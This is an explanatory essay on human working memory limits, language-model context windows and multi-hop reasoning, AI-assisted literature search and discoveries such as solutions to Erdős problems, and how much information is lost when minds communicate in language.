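A mind that keeps several possibilities open has to hold them in working memory, and people have very little of it. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller suggested, as a rough estimate, that people can hold about seven chunks of information for a short time. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2001) reviewed a wide range of experiments and put the limit at about four.

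People often remember more items by silently repeating them, but experimenters can prevent this by making them say something else aloud. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* reports that when Zhijian Chen and Nelson Cowan did this, people remembered about three chunks, whether each chunk was a single word or a pair of words they had learned together. So they remembered about twice as many words when the words were paired.

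*Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes a long debate among psychologists about why working memory is limited. One theory is that it has about four slots, and people forget whatever doesn't get a slot. The other is that people can hold any number of items, but the items share a fixed resource, so each one becomes less precise as the number grows.

Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, argues that the limit on working memory applies to the connections between things. He gave people lists of words and then tested them on one word from each list. They made more mistakes with longer lists, but their wrong answers were nearly always other words from the same list, so they still knew which words they had seen and had only lost track of which was which. If Oberauer is right, a mind with a better working memory would have to keep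 track of more connections, which is harder than storing more items.

### How many things can people relate at once?

The psychologist Graeme Halford and his colleagues tested this in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). They showed people bar graphs and asked them to complete a verbal description of each one. A graph of an interaction between two variables might show that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and that the preference is stronger for chocolate cakes than for carrot cakes. With a third variable, that difference between chocolate and carrot cakes might depend on whether the cakes are iced.

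The 30 participants were academics and graduate students who had experience with this sort of data. To control for the amount of reading, the researchers compared one problem about four variables with two problems about three variables that together had the same number of bars. People were slower and less accurate with four variables than with three, and with five they did no better than chance. The University of Queensland (2005) quoted a typical comment on the problems with four variables: "Everything fell apart and I had to go back".

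Someone with a pencil could still work out a five-way interaction. If each variable has two values, the graph has 32 bars. Subtracting them in pairs gives 16 differences, subtracting those in pairs gives eight, and so on until one number is left. This takes 31 subtractions, each involving only two numbers. But that person might have very little sense of how the five variables work together, while a mind that could take in all five at once might see it immediately.

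Halford's team produced what is probably the best experimental evidence that some ideas are too large for human working memory, although it suggests a difference in understanding rather than in principle. The evidence comes from a small group and an unusual type of problem. The team chose problems that are hard to break up or chunk, whereas people who spend years on a subject usually find ways to do both.

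### Does more working memory make people reason better?

People with better working memory tend to do better on reasoning tests. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of 86 samples with an average correlation of 0.48. Analyses that correct for measurement error give 0.72 or 0.85. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one score that the other could predict, which here is 23%, 52% and 72%. Part of the overlap may arise because some studies used arithmetic to measure both memory and reasoning.

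If better working memory caused better reasoning, training people's memory should improve their reasoning. An early experiment seemed to show this using an exercise called dual n-back, in which people follow two streams of items and say whether each new item matches the one a certain number of steps earlier. Later experiments with better control groups mostly failed to find the effect. In one that Hagemann and colleagues describe, people who practised for 20 days improved by 44% at the exercise but did no better than the control groups on reasoning puzzles.

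*Working memory training does not improve performance on measures of intelligence* (Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme, 2016) combined 145 comparisons from 87 publications. Training improved people's scores on other memory tests, at least for a while. But when the control group had also done an activity, there was no convincing improvement in reasoning, reading comprehension or arithmetic. Studies with larger memory gains didn't have larger gains in these skills either. Short training programmes might be too weak to have an effect, though *Training Working Memory for Two Years* (Watrin, Hülür and Wilhelm, 2022) found no evidence of transfer to intelligence even after two years.

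A large experiment with children had a different result. In *The Impact of Working Memory Training on Children's Cognitive and Noncognitive Skills*, Berger, Fehr and colleagues (2023) studied 572 first graders in Mainz, Germany. They randomly chose 15 of 31 classes to spend 25 school lessons on memory training instead of their usual mathematics or German. The training had no detectable effect on reasoning soon afterwards, but about a year later the trained children did 0.24 to 0.38 standard deviations better in geometry, on a standard reasoning test and at resisting impulses. Three years after the training, they were about 16 percentage points more likely to enter the academic type of secondary school.

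The delay makes sense if memory helps children learn and the benefits build up. Most other studies stopped measuring after a few months, so they might have missed a delayed effect. But a single experiment with young children is limited evidence, and the children may have gained mainly from learning to concentrate.

It is also unclear whether training makes working memory larger. In the late 1970s, the psychologists Anders Ericsson and William Chase worked with a student, Steve Faloon, who could at first repeat about seven digits, which is normal. After more than 200 hours of practice over 20 months, he could repeat 79. He was a keen runner and remembered groups of digits as running times, so 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a very fast mile. He then arranged these groups into larger groups. When the researchers gave him letters instead, he could remember only about six.

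The student had learned to make better chunks of digits, and his working memory seems to have stayed the same size. *The Emergence of Miller's Magic Number on a Sparse Distributed Memory* (Linhares, Chada and Aranha, 2011) points out that chunks can contain other chunks, as paragraphs contain phrases, which contain words, which contain letters. Four chunks can therefore cover a great deal. But this also means we can learn little from the training studies about an AI that really had ten times as much working memory, and perhaps nobody has ever tested such a mind.

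Hagemann and colleagues tested the reverse by limiting how much working memory people had available. They had 60 people solve difficult reasoning puzzles while doing a second task. People who had to keep producing random numbers, which takes a lot of attention, solved fewer puzzles, but those whose second task only occupied their memory for sounds or positions did about as well as usual. The second tasks explained 15% of the variation in puzzle scores, compared with about 40% when another group did the same tasks during memory tests.

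So working memory does seem to affect reasoning, but a lot of reasoning depends on something else. The result suggests that controlling attention matters more than storage. However, the experiment had only about 15 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of storage. If control does matter more, giving an AI more storage without better control over it might not help its reasoning much.

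### Can paper replace working memory?

People with pencil and paper can store as much as they like, but they have to keep looking at the paper and writing on it. Similarly, a computer's processor can calculate only with numbers in a small, fast memory, and it has to fetch everything else from a large, slow one. Hong and Kung (1981), in *I/O Complexity*, worked out the minimum number of these transfers that various calculations need.

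One of their examples is multiplying two square grids of numbers, called matrices. If each has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications. A fast memory that holds 300 numbers has room for a 10-by-10 block from each matrix and a 10-by-10 block of the answer. After fetching 200 numbers, the processor can do 1,000 multiplications with them, so the whole task takes about 200 million transfers. If the memory holds 30,000 numbers, the blocks can be 100 by 100. The processor can then do a million multiplications for every 20,000 numbers it fetches, and the task takes about 20 million transfers.

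A hundred times as much memory therefore means a tenth as many transfers. Hong and Kung proved that no arrangement of the ordinary method can improve on this square-root relationship by more than a constant factor. *A Tight I/O Lower Bound for Matrix Multiplication* (2017) discusses later bounds that change the constant but keep the square root.

Other tasks benefit from extra memory to different degrees. The following figures use results from Hong and Kung and from *Advanced Data Structures*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Demaine, Mudigonda and colleagues (2012). They apply to tasks much too large to fit in the fast memory.

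| Task | Effect of 100 times as much fast memory |
|---|---|
| Sorting a list by repeatedly swapping neighbours | About 100 times fewer transfers |
| Multiplying two matrices by the ordinary method | About 10 times fewer |
| Splitting a sound into its frequencies (the fast Fourier transform) | About 1.7 times fewer, going from 1,000 numbers to 100,000 |
| Reading through a list once | Almost no change |

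Most of these practical differences are gradual, but Hong and Kung also describe a calculation in which memory has something like a threshold. In a table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, for example, each number depends on the one to its left and the one calculated before it in its own column. The calculation runs down one column and up the next, so each column must be finished before the next can start. With a memory that holds ten numbers, or even a hundred, this takes something like a million transfers or more, because almost the whole column has to go to slow storage and back each time. With room for slightly more than a full column, the calculation only requires fetching the first 1,000 numbers and storing the last 1,000.

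If some ideas are like this table, a modest increase in working memory might make little difference unless it lets the whole idea fit, in which case the difference could be enormous. It would still be a difference in speed, since the person with paper eventually gets the same numbers. But nobody may ever try a calculation that takes hundreds of times as long.

Hong and Kung's theory leaves out another disadvantage of paper. In their calculations, the order in which the processor will need the numbers is known in advance, but a scientist with a thousand pages of notes often doesn't know which page is relevant. She may never compare a fact on page 40 with one on page 700, whereas if both were in her working memory, she might notice a contradiction between them without looking for one.

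### Why not just have a bigger one?

Human working memory might be small because it does more than store items. Suppose the mind automatically considers how every possible group of those items fits together. Each extra item then doubles the number of groups. Four items have 16 subsets, counting single items and the empty set, while 40 have about a trillion. Expanding this kind of working memory from four items to 40 would therefore take almost 70 billion times as much computation.

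Nobody has shown that brains work this way, and the amount of work depends heavily on what they do with the items. If a brain only compares items in pairs, going from four items to 40 raises the number of pairs from six to 780, which is only 130 times as much work. If it tries the items in every order, going from five items to nine already takes about 3,000 times as much.

Attention in language models compares tokens in pairs. In a prompt of a million tokens, comparing each token with itself and every earlier one takes about 500 billion comparisons each time attention is applied. Computers can do that many, and it is fewer than the roughly one trillion subsets of 40 items. An AI can therefore relate a very large number of things to one another if comparing them in pairs is enough.

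Comparing items two at a time isn't always enough. In 2023 the computer scientists Clayton Sanford, Daniel Hsu and Matus Telgarsky compared two tasks in which a model gets a list of numbers. In the first, the model has to determine for each number whether another number in the list combines with it to give a certain total. A single small attention layer can do this. In the second, it has to determine whether any two other numbers combine with it to give the total. They proved that a single layer can do this only if its size grows nearly in proportion to the length of the list. They suspected that several layers couldn't solve the problem efficiently either, but they couldn't prove it.

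As in a search with many options, good judgement would let an AI ignore nearly all the combinations of items in its working memory. But the usefulness of a larger working memory would then be limited by how well the AI could guess which items belong together.

### Is a context window a working memory?

Language models can be used to test some of this, because their context windows already hold far more than people can hold in mind. A window of a million tokens has room for several long novels, and every token in it can influence what the model writes next. In that respect, the window is much more like working memory than like a shelf of books, where a reader has to find the right page first.

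In other respects the window is more like paper, because an ordinary model can add text to it but can't change what is already there. When something changes, the model has to write down the new version to keep track of it. The part of a model that resembles deliberate thought may also be much smaller than its window. The researchers at Anthropic who looked for a shared workspace in Claude usually found no more than about 25 meaningful concepts active at one token.

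Jen-tse Huang and colleagues tested in 2025 whether language models can hold something in mind without writing it down. They asked models to think of a number from one to ten and then, in separate copies of the conversation, asked whether the number was one, two, and so on. If a model has picked a number, its chances of saying yes to the ten questions should add up to 100%. Often they didn't, and some models said no to nearly every number. A person can easily keep a number in mind this way. A model that writes private notes before it answers can also do the task, but then the number is stored in the notes.

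The standard early test of a long context window was to hide one sentence in a long text and ask about it. Models became almost perfect at this, partly because they could look for words that appeared in both the question and the hidden sentence. *NoLiMa*, a test that Ali Modarressi and colleagues published in February 2025, removes this clue. The text might mention that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. GPT-4o got 99.3% right with short texts but only 69.7% with 32,000 tokens, a quarter of its window. Most of the other models did much worse.

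Models have improved quickly at finding things in long texts. In another test, the model reads a long conversation with several almost identical requests, such as requests for a poem on the same subject, and has to reproduce the reply to one of them. With eight such requests in a million tokens, Anthropic reported a score of 18.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) and 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

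Combining information from the whole text is harder for a model. *Oolong*, a test by Amanda Bertsch and colleagues from November 2025, gives the model a long list of short texts and asks questions such as which type of text is most common. The texts have no labels, so the model has to classify each one and keep count. With 128,000 tokens of text, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. Each classification is easy, and a patient person could do the task with tally marks. Newer models have probably improved, but the result shows that a mind can have thousands of items available at once without being able to reason about them all together.

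Questions about pairs were harder still. In December 2025 Alex Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab tested GPT-5 on a version of *Oolong* in which it had to list all the pairs of entries that met certain conditions. The text was 32,000 tokens long and fitted easily into GPT-5's context window. GPT-5 scored less than 0.1%, where 100% means finding every correct pair and no wrong ones. A model can't necessarily reason about every pair of facts in a text, even though attention compares every pair of tokens.

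### Can many small memories replace a large one?

Zhang and his colleagues then had GPT-5 do the same task using a method they call a recursive language model. A computer stores the long text. Instead of reading it directly, the model writes short programs to look at parts of it and send them to other copies of itself. GPT-5 now scored 58%. The method also worked on collections of documents far too long for any context window. Some of the improvement came from an external aid, ordinary programs, which can list pairs without missing any.

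The idea that many minds with little memory could do the work of one mind with a large memory is older than these models. Ought, a research organisation, called it factored cognition and tested it with people. In an experiment published in 2020, participants judged short arguments about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument but not the review or the other steps. Together they could identify some of the bad arguments, because false claims often needed an implausible step. But they disagreed a lot about which steps were valid, even though no argument had more than about five steps. People had trouble telling what a step meant without seeing the rest of the argument.

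Tasks with clear steps are much easier to divide. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Elliot Meyerson and colleagues, November 2025) showed this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. The player moves one disc at a time, may use a third peg, and can never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. The researchers gave each move to fresh copies of a small language model, which saw the current position, the previous move and the general strategy. The copies voted on each move until one answer was three votes ahead, and the system completed the puzzle without a mistake.

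The copies succeeded because they voted on each move. Each copy got roughly one move in 500 wrong. At that rate, a single line of copies without voting would make about 2,100 mistakes over the whole puzzle. Suppose instead that a move is accepted only once it leads by three votes. If the copies make mistakes independently, and always choose the same wrong move when they do, the risk of error falls to about one in 124 million per move, or less than 1% for the whole puzzle.

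The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The position of the discs contains everything a worker needs to know about the past. The researchers also supplied the strategy, so the system had to carry out a million steps but didn't have to discover how to solve the puzzle.

Computing theory shows how far such a division can go. Imagine a line of workers who each look at one yes-or-no fact, receive one of five possible messages from the previous worker and pass one of the five on to the next. In 1986 David Barrington proved that if a logical formula combines facts two at a time and has d levels, 4^d of these workers are enough to evaluate it. His proof refuted some computer scientists' suspicion that such a line would need an unmanageable number of workers just to tell whether most of the facts were "yes". A formula with ten levels can depend on 1,024 facts, and about a million workers could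 evaluate it, although none of them would remember more than one message out of five. However, someone who knows the formula has to write the workers' instructions.

Finding the right question can be harder to divide among many readers. Suppose 300 people each read one page of a detective novel and have to work out who the murderer is. The reader of page 12 sees that the gardener was wearing gloves and doesn't mention it, because nothing on that page makes gloves seem important. The reader of page 240 learns that the killer left no fingerprints. The group can solve the case with a second round of reading, but only if someone thinks to ask everyone about gloves.

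The readers could instead compare every page with every other. There are 44,850 pairs of pages, which is manageable for a large group and trivial for an AI with many copies. Comparing every group of three pages takes about 4.5 million readings. But if the solution makes sense only to someone who sees ten particular pages together, the readers would have more than a billion billion groups of ten to try. One reader who knew the whole book might do far better, as long as some of the clues made her think of the others. Without those associations, she would have just as many combinations to choose from, even with all 300 pages in mind.

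## What would faster and wider recall make possible?

Scientists may hold clues that make sense only together, like the readers who each had one page of a detective novel. PubMed, the main index of medical research, adds more than a million articles a year, and a person who read ten a day would read less than 0.5% of them. If a fact in one article would solve a puzzle in another, quite possibly nobody has read both.

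An AI could have read both, and might think of one when it came across the other. A team of specialists seems a poor substitute. If a thousand of them, each from a different field, met in pairs for an hour at a time, everyone could meet everyone else in 999 hours, or about 25 weeks of full-time work. But in each meeting, neither person would know which of their thousands of facts to mention.

### How well do people and models recall what they know?

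In 1974 the psychologist John Anderson taught participants sentences such as "The hippie is in the park". Each person or place appeared in one, two or three of the sentences. Participants took about 1.1 seconds to recognise a sentence when its person and place appeared in no other, and nearly 1.4 seconds when each appeared in three. Psychologists call this the fan effect, because facts fan out from a concept. In Anderson's explanation, a concept has a limited amount of activation to divide among its facts, so each fact gets less as their number grows.

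Experts aren't the slowest people to remember facts about their own subject, although the fan effect seems to imply that they should be. A later experiment suggests a reason. People who learned that Marty broke a bottle and that he didn't delay a trip had less trouble remembering these facts if they also learned that he was christening a ship. The third fact joins the others into a story, which people can remember more like one chunk. So the fan effect is worst for facts that nobody has connected yet, which are the ones that matter most for discovering new connections.

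A standard language model does about the same amount of calculation for each token however many facts it knows about a subject, so it doesn't slow down in this way. But it can sometimes recall a fact it has stored only when the question is asked in one direction. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time.

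### Fish oil and cold fingers

The classic example of an overlooked connection comes from Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago. It concerns Raynaud's disease, in which cold makes the blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow so much that the skin turns white or blue. In 1986 Swanson put together two sets of medical articles:

1. Articles on Raynaud's reported that patients often had unusually thick blood, platelets that clumped together too easily, and blood vessels that narrowed too readily.
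2. Articles on fish oil reported that it made blood thinner, platelets less likely to clump and blood vessels less likely to narrow.
3. So fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. Swanson found no article that said this, and the two groups of researchers hardly ever cited each other.

He called such connections "undiscovered public knowledge". In general, one group knows that A affects B, another knows that B affects C, and nobody has asked whether A affects C.

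Three years later, doctors tested the idea on 32 patients in a double-blind trial, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). Half of the patients took capsules of fish oil and the rest took olive oil. Fish oil delayed attacks in the cold for patients with primary Raynaud's, which has no known underlying cause, but not for those whose Raynaud's came from another disease. EBSCO's *Natural treatments for Raynaud's phenomenon* still describes the evidence for fish-oil supplements as preliminary. The doctors justified their trial by citing fish oil's effect on blood vessels, so specialists might have made the connection without Swanson.

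Each step of Swanson's reasoning is easy, but choosing which facts to put side by side is hard. If a disease has 20 known features, and 200 foods, drugs or habits affect each of them, there are up to 4,000 possible treatments, and nearly all of them will be useless or harmful. Swanson and Neil Smalheiser later wrote a program that listed the terms two sets of articles had in common, but a person still had to judge which ones were meaningful.

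### Why had models made so few connections?

In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why language models had memorised so much of human knowledge without making a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a possible cure. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025) repeats an early reply, that the models probably had made such connections but nobody had asked for them, and describes it as less convincing two years later.

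Nobody knows whether Patel is right about people, since no one has ever known that much. Kim Peek, who partly inspired the film *Rain Man*, reportedly knew thousands of books by heart but isn't known for any discovery. He is weak evidence, though, because he was born without a corpus callosum and had trouble with abstract reasoning.

One possible explanation is that models store facts but can't combine them. Researchers test this with two-hop questions, which require two facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught four models, including GPT-4o, invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They then asked where Russ's spouse was born. The models knew both facts and were usually right when they could write out the steps, but they did no better than guessing when they had to answer immediately.

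The models did better when both facts had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt. They could also sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. After learning which programming language a fictional person liked, a small model correctly answered questions about that language's creator or release year roughly 20% of the time. So models can combine facts without writing out their reasoning, but they do it worst with facts they learned separately, which is how a reader of both sets of Swanson's articles would have learned them.

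Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found the same problem in small models trained from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 fictional people. The models correctly answered 97% of questions about single facts but only about 1% of two-hop questions. Extra training texts that combined facts raised two-hop accuracy to as much as 78%, but only for people who appeared in those texts. For everyone else it stayed at 1 or 2%, which suggests that the models had learned about particular people, not how to combine facts in general.

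Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, looked inside a small model to see where the second step fails. To use the example about Russ, the lower layers correctly work out that his spouse is Hay. The upper layers then need to look up where Hay was born. But the model learned to look up that fact in its lower layers, and its upper layers only learned to turn a finished answer into a token. The model did much better when its hidden states passed through the same layers twice, so that the layers that looked up the first fact could also look up the second. The failure therefore seems to come from the usual design and training of these models, and engineers may be able to fix it.

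Larger models do better but still miss many questions that need several facts. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, October 2026) tested openly available models with written reasoning turned off. Its questions, such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?", used real facts that each model knew. Three large models, from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, correctly answered 37 to 64% of the questions that needed two facts and at most 12% of those that needed four. *Omanic* (2026) similarly reports about 60% accuracy for immediate answers to questions whose parts the model could answer.

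When Detkov and colleagues put the facts in the prompt, using invented names and adding many irrelevant facts, the three models correctly answered every two-fact question and at least 94% of the three-fact questions. Small models often fail even then. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) gave models of up to eight billion parameters a few sentences about people's birth years, including some that said one person was born in the same year as another. The best models answered about 50% of two-hop questions correctly, compared with 33% for guessing. These models had only basic training on text. But in *Composition Collapse* (2026), a seven-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions still failed 89% of the time on problems whose parts it could solve.

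Even the large models struggled when the facts branched. Detkov and colleagues gave them a random network of 50 to 60 points, with about three links per point, and asked for any point exactly two links from a given start. The models succeeded 9 to 40% of the time. Scientific knowledge is more like this network than a single chain, because most facts connect to several others.

A model can still combine facts in writing, and models that write private notes before they answer do so all the time. But if a model has to write out a connection to make it, each thread can consider only one or a few connections at a time. The model may have an enormous amount of stored knowledge, but it never connects most of it with the rest.

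### Daydreaming as an algorithm

The other explanations are that nothing leads a model to look for connections, and that it can't tell which ones are good. The writer Gwern Branwen discusses both in the 2025 essay *LLM Daydreaming*. People keep thinking when they have no task, and sometimes have an idea about something they haven't considered for years, but a language model runs only when prompted. It also usually stays the same after training, so it can't build on its own earlier ideas, rather like a person who can't form new memories.

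The essay proposes giving a model something like daydreams:

1. Pick two items at random from a large store of facts and ideas.
2. Ask a model to look for a connection that isn't obvious, such as a shared structure, a contradiction or a new hypothesis.
3. Ask a critic, which can be the same model with different instructions, to score the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. Add the best results to the store, so that later rounds can combine them with other things.

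A store of n items contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 items make 499,500 pairs and a million make about 500 billion. Going through all the pairs of a million items would cost about $500 million if a model used 1,000 tokens on each pair at one dollar per million tokens. The essay suggests sampling pairs instead, and makes a rough guess, based on human daydreaming, that this background search might cost up to 20 times as much as the work that users ask for.

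A large company could afford $500 million, so judging the results may be the bigger problem. Suppose one pair in a million leads to a valuable idea, for a total of 500,000. If the critic approves all of those but also one in every thousand worthless ideas, it will approve about 500 million worthless ideas, or 1,000 for every valuable one. A computer can often check a formal mathematical proof quickly, but the final check in medicine is a trial like the one with 32 patients, and nobody can run 500 million of those.

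Some discoveries need three or more ideas. A million items form about 330,000 times as many groups of three as pairs. The essay argues that the system can mostly skip searching these groups, because if any two of the three ideas make an interesting combination, it will store that combination and can add the third idea later. This wouldn't work when the ideas are interesting only as a group of three, but the essay suggests such cases may be too rare to be worth searching for.

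### Lost solutions to Erdős problems

Models have been much more successful when asked to look for something specific. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems in papers and letters over several decades. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website. He marked a problem as "open" if he knew of no solution, but sometimes a solution had already appeared in a journal and been forgotten.

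In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke announced that GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten problems listed as open, and significant partial progress on 11 others. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, then wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems, which made it sound as though GPT-5 had solved them itself. He deleted the post after other researchers objected. His colleague Sébastien Bubeck had been more accurate when he called GPT-5 "superhuman at literature search".

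Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025), in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, explain why a model can be good at this. Different fields often use different words for the same thing, so a search for the usual terms misses relevant work. GPT-5 could look for the underlying idea instead. This advantage in recall would have helped with Swanson's two sets of articles.

But models also overlook existing work. At Christmas 2025, two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, announced that an AI had solved Problem 333. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, another user pointed out a few hours later that Erdős had resolved it himself in a 1977 paper. Either the model had never learned about the paper, or it knew the argument but didn't recall its source, or it failed to recall the argument at all.

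This happens quite often. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts entries from a public record of AI work on the problems up to the end of June 2026. The record included about 80 literature searches and about 80 solutions that AI produced with little human help and without anyone knowing of similar published work. People later found something comparable in the literature for about three in ten of these solutions.

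Google DeepMind used its Gemini models on 700 problems listed as open. Quanta reports that the team solved four and found old solutions to nine, while *From Solvers to Research* counts five new solutions and eight old ones. By either count, the team found old solutions more often than it produced new ones.

### Viruses with borrowed tails

Google's AI co-scientist produced a more ambitious example in February 2025. In this system, several copies of a Gemini model propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had been studying pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria. These pieces build their own protein shells but need a tail from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, to get into a new cell. A phage tail usually fits only a few kinds of bacteria, so it was puzzling that nearly identical pieces turned up in very different species.

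Penadés's team had found the answer in experiments but hadn't published it. The DNA can take tails from many different phages, and each tail lets it into different bacteria. The researchers gave the co-scientist a short description of the puzzle, and after two days it ranked this explanation first. Their own work had taken years, but much of that time went into experiments, which the AI didn't do.

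New Scientist later reported that the AI's material included a 2023 paper in which the same team had already shown that the DNA takes tails from phages. The remaining step was to suggest that the tails could come from phages that infect other species. Penadés said that all the parts of the answer had been published separately and that the system had put them together. The case is quite similar to Swanson's discovery, except that the AI began with a well-chosen question and a paper that contained much of the answer. It is good evidence that a model can combine published facts into a useful hypothesis, but little evidence of whether the model would have thought to ask the question.

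### Connections between distant fields

By 2026 Patel's description of models no longer held true in mathematics. In May an unreleased OpenAI model used tools from algebraic number theory to disprove a conjecture by Erdős about distances between points on a plane. Quanta reports that nobody had successfully applied ideas from that distant field to the problem before, and that within days mathematicians had used related techniques to solve other important problems.

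GPT-5.4 Pro's solution to Erdős Problem 1196, which took about 80 minutes to find, also joined two fields. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said the solution revealed a previously undescribed connection between the structure of whole numbers and Markov processes, in which each random step depends only on the current state. He thought the connection could matter well beyond this problem.

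These successes required much more than recall, since the models had to make the borrowed ideas work. They are also exceptions. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a collection of problems that Bloom selected, notes that many of the problems AI had solved were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. It lists the conjecture about distances as one of three notable exceptions. But a model that knows thousands of techniques and can try them on hundreds of neglected problems has a practical advantage even if each attempt is routine.

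### Does wider recall bring deeper understanding?

Better recall can make a practical difference. Some of the solutions GPT-5 found had been in print for decades, but mathematicians who wanted them hadn't found them. Better recall doesn't make a difference in principle, though, because a person with unlimited time could read every article and compare every pair.

Recall by itself also seems to do little for understanding. Once Swanson had made his connection, anyone could follow it in three sentences. The proof about distances was much harder, but mathematicians checked it and wrote a simpler version. People can usually understand a connection between two ideas they already understand, even if they would never have looked for it.

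Wider recall might still help indirectly by providing better chunks. The student who learned to repeat 79 digits relied on his knowledge of running times. Similarly, a mind with an expert's chunks in every field might fit an argument from ten fields into a small working memory, while a human specialist would have to work through most of it piece by piece. This is conjecture, and the two-hop experiments show that storing facts from many fields isn't enough to join them into useful chunks. People can also become experts in two or three fields, so the advantage would be clearest for ideas that need many fields at once. Swanson's connection and the ones AI has found so far don't seem to need that many.

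## How much is lost when minds communicate in language?

If ten specialists each hold part of the knowledge that a discovery requires, they have to share it, and speech is slow. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019) found in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* that speech in 17 languages carries information at roughly the same rate, about 39 bits per second. According to CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a syllable carries five to eight bits, depending on the language. At five bits, guessing the next syllable is about as hard as guessing which of 32 equally likely options someone has picked.

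Speakers of languages that carry more information per syllable say fewer syllables per second. According to the magazine Natural History, Vietnamese carries eight bits per syllable and its speakers say 5.25 syllables per second, which comes to 42 bits per second. Spanish carries only about five bits per syllable, but its speakers say 7.7 syllables per second. These figures leave out most of the context that helps a listener guess what comes next. If each letter carries only about one bit, as in the estimate for typists, someone who speaks 150 words a minute conveys about 12 bits a second.

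Language models seem to lose far more when they put their thoughts into words. In *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation*, Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026) call text "a lossy projection" of the model's internal state. Each hidden state in the small model they tested has 1,536 numbers of 16 bits each, or 24,576 bits in total. The model picks each token from a vocabulary of about 152,000, so a token can carry at most about 17.2 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 152,000. The hidden state is more than 1,400 times as large.

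### Why size is not information

A million digits of pi take up about 3.3 million bits, but sending them to someone who has a program for calculating pi tells her nothing new. A hidden state is similar, because the model calculates it from the text.

A model that has read only one token, from a vocabulary of 152,000, has at most 152,000 possible hidden states at any given layer. Someone who sees all 1,536 numbers in the hidden state can work out which token it was, but learns at most 17.2 bits. After ten tokens the maximum is 172 bits. A hidden state can't carry its full 24,576 bits until the model has read about 1,430 tokens, or roughly a thousand words, and those tokens can carry just as much as text.

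The same goes for the KV cache, which an identical model can recompute from the full text, apart from tiny rounding differences. That text includes everything the first model wrote, so it also records which tokens the software picked at random.

Even thoughts that a model never writes down can be recovered this way. Claude worked out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence, and an identical model given the same instructions and the same half-finished sentence would have had "seven" in the same hidden states.

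Sharing a cache can still save a lot of computation. A model with 70 billion parameters needs at least 1.8 × 10^16 operations to read a prompt of 128,000 tokens. A machine that does 10^15 operations a second would take about 18 seconds, while a 100-gigabit-per-second link could deliver the finished 40-gibibyte cache in about 3.4 seconds. A mind with thousands of threads could save a lot of time this way, but no thread would learn anything it couldn't have worked out from the full text.

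### When something does get lost

People never have this advantage, because their brains differ and nobody has a transcript of everything that led to a thought. AI systems often lack this advantage too.

Communicating in language loses information partly because messages are usually summaries. Suppose a model reads a 50,000-token contract and sends a 200-token summary to an identical copy of itself. The contract can hold up to 860,000 bits and the summary at most 3,440. If someone asks the copy about the notice period and the summary omits it, the copy can't answer. Sending the first model's cache would have let the copy answer, but so would sending the full contract.

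Text also loses something when the receiver is a different kind of mind. If a grandmaster tells a beginner that White's dark squares are weak, both can see the whole board, but the beginner can't work out what the grandmaster sees in it. Sotala, who traced misunderstandings to differences in people's concepts, suggested that a digital mind could have a module that simulates many different minds' interpretations of a message and adds whatever is needed to rule out the wrong ones. He treated higher bandwidth as a separate advantage, which seems right, since the beginner wouldn't understand any better if the grandmaster talked ten times as fast.

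Finally, two identical models may have received different text. Deng and colleagues gave one copy of a model a passage containing the answer to a question, and another copy the same passage with the answer blanked out. The second copy can't reconstruct the missing words, so an internal state from the first can give it new information. But the answers were at most four words long, so a very short message could have done the same if the sender could identify the missing words.

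### Sharing what copies have learned

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has argued that digital minds are much better than people at sharing what they learn. Engineers can run identical copies of a model on many computers and give each copy different texts. Each copy works out how to change its parameters to predict its own texts better. The computers then average these changes, and every copy applies the result. If one copy would raise a certain parameter by 0.03 and another would lower it by 0.01, both raise it by 0.01. With a thousand copies, each can learn from a thousand times as much text as it has read itself.

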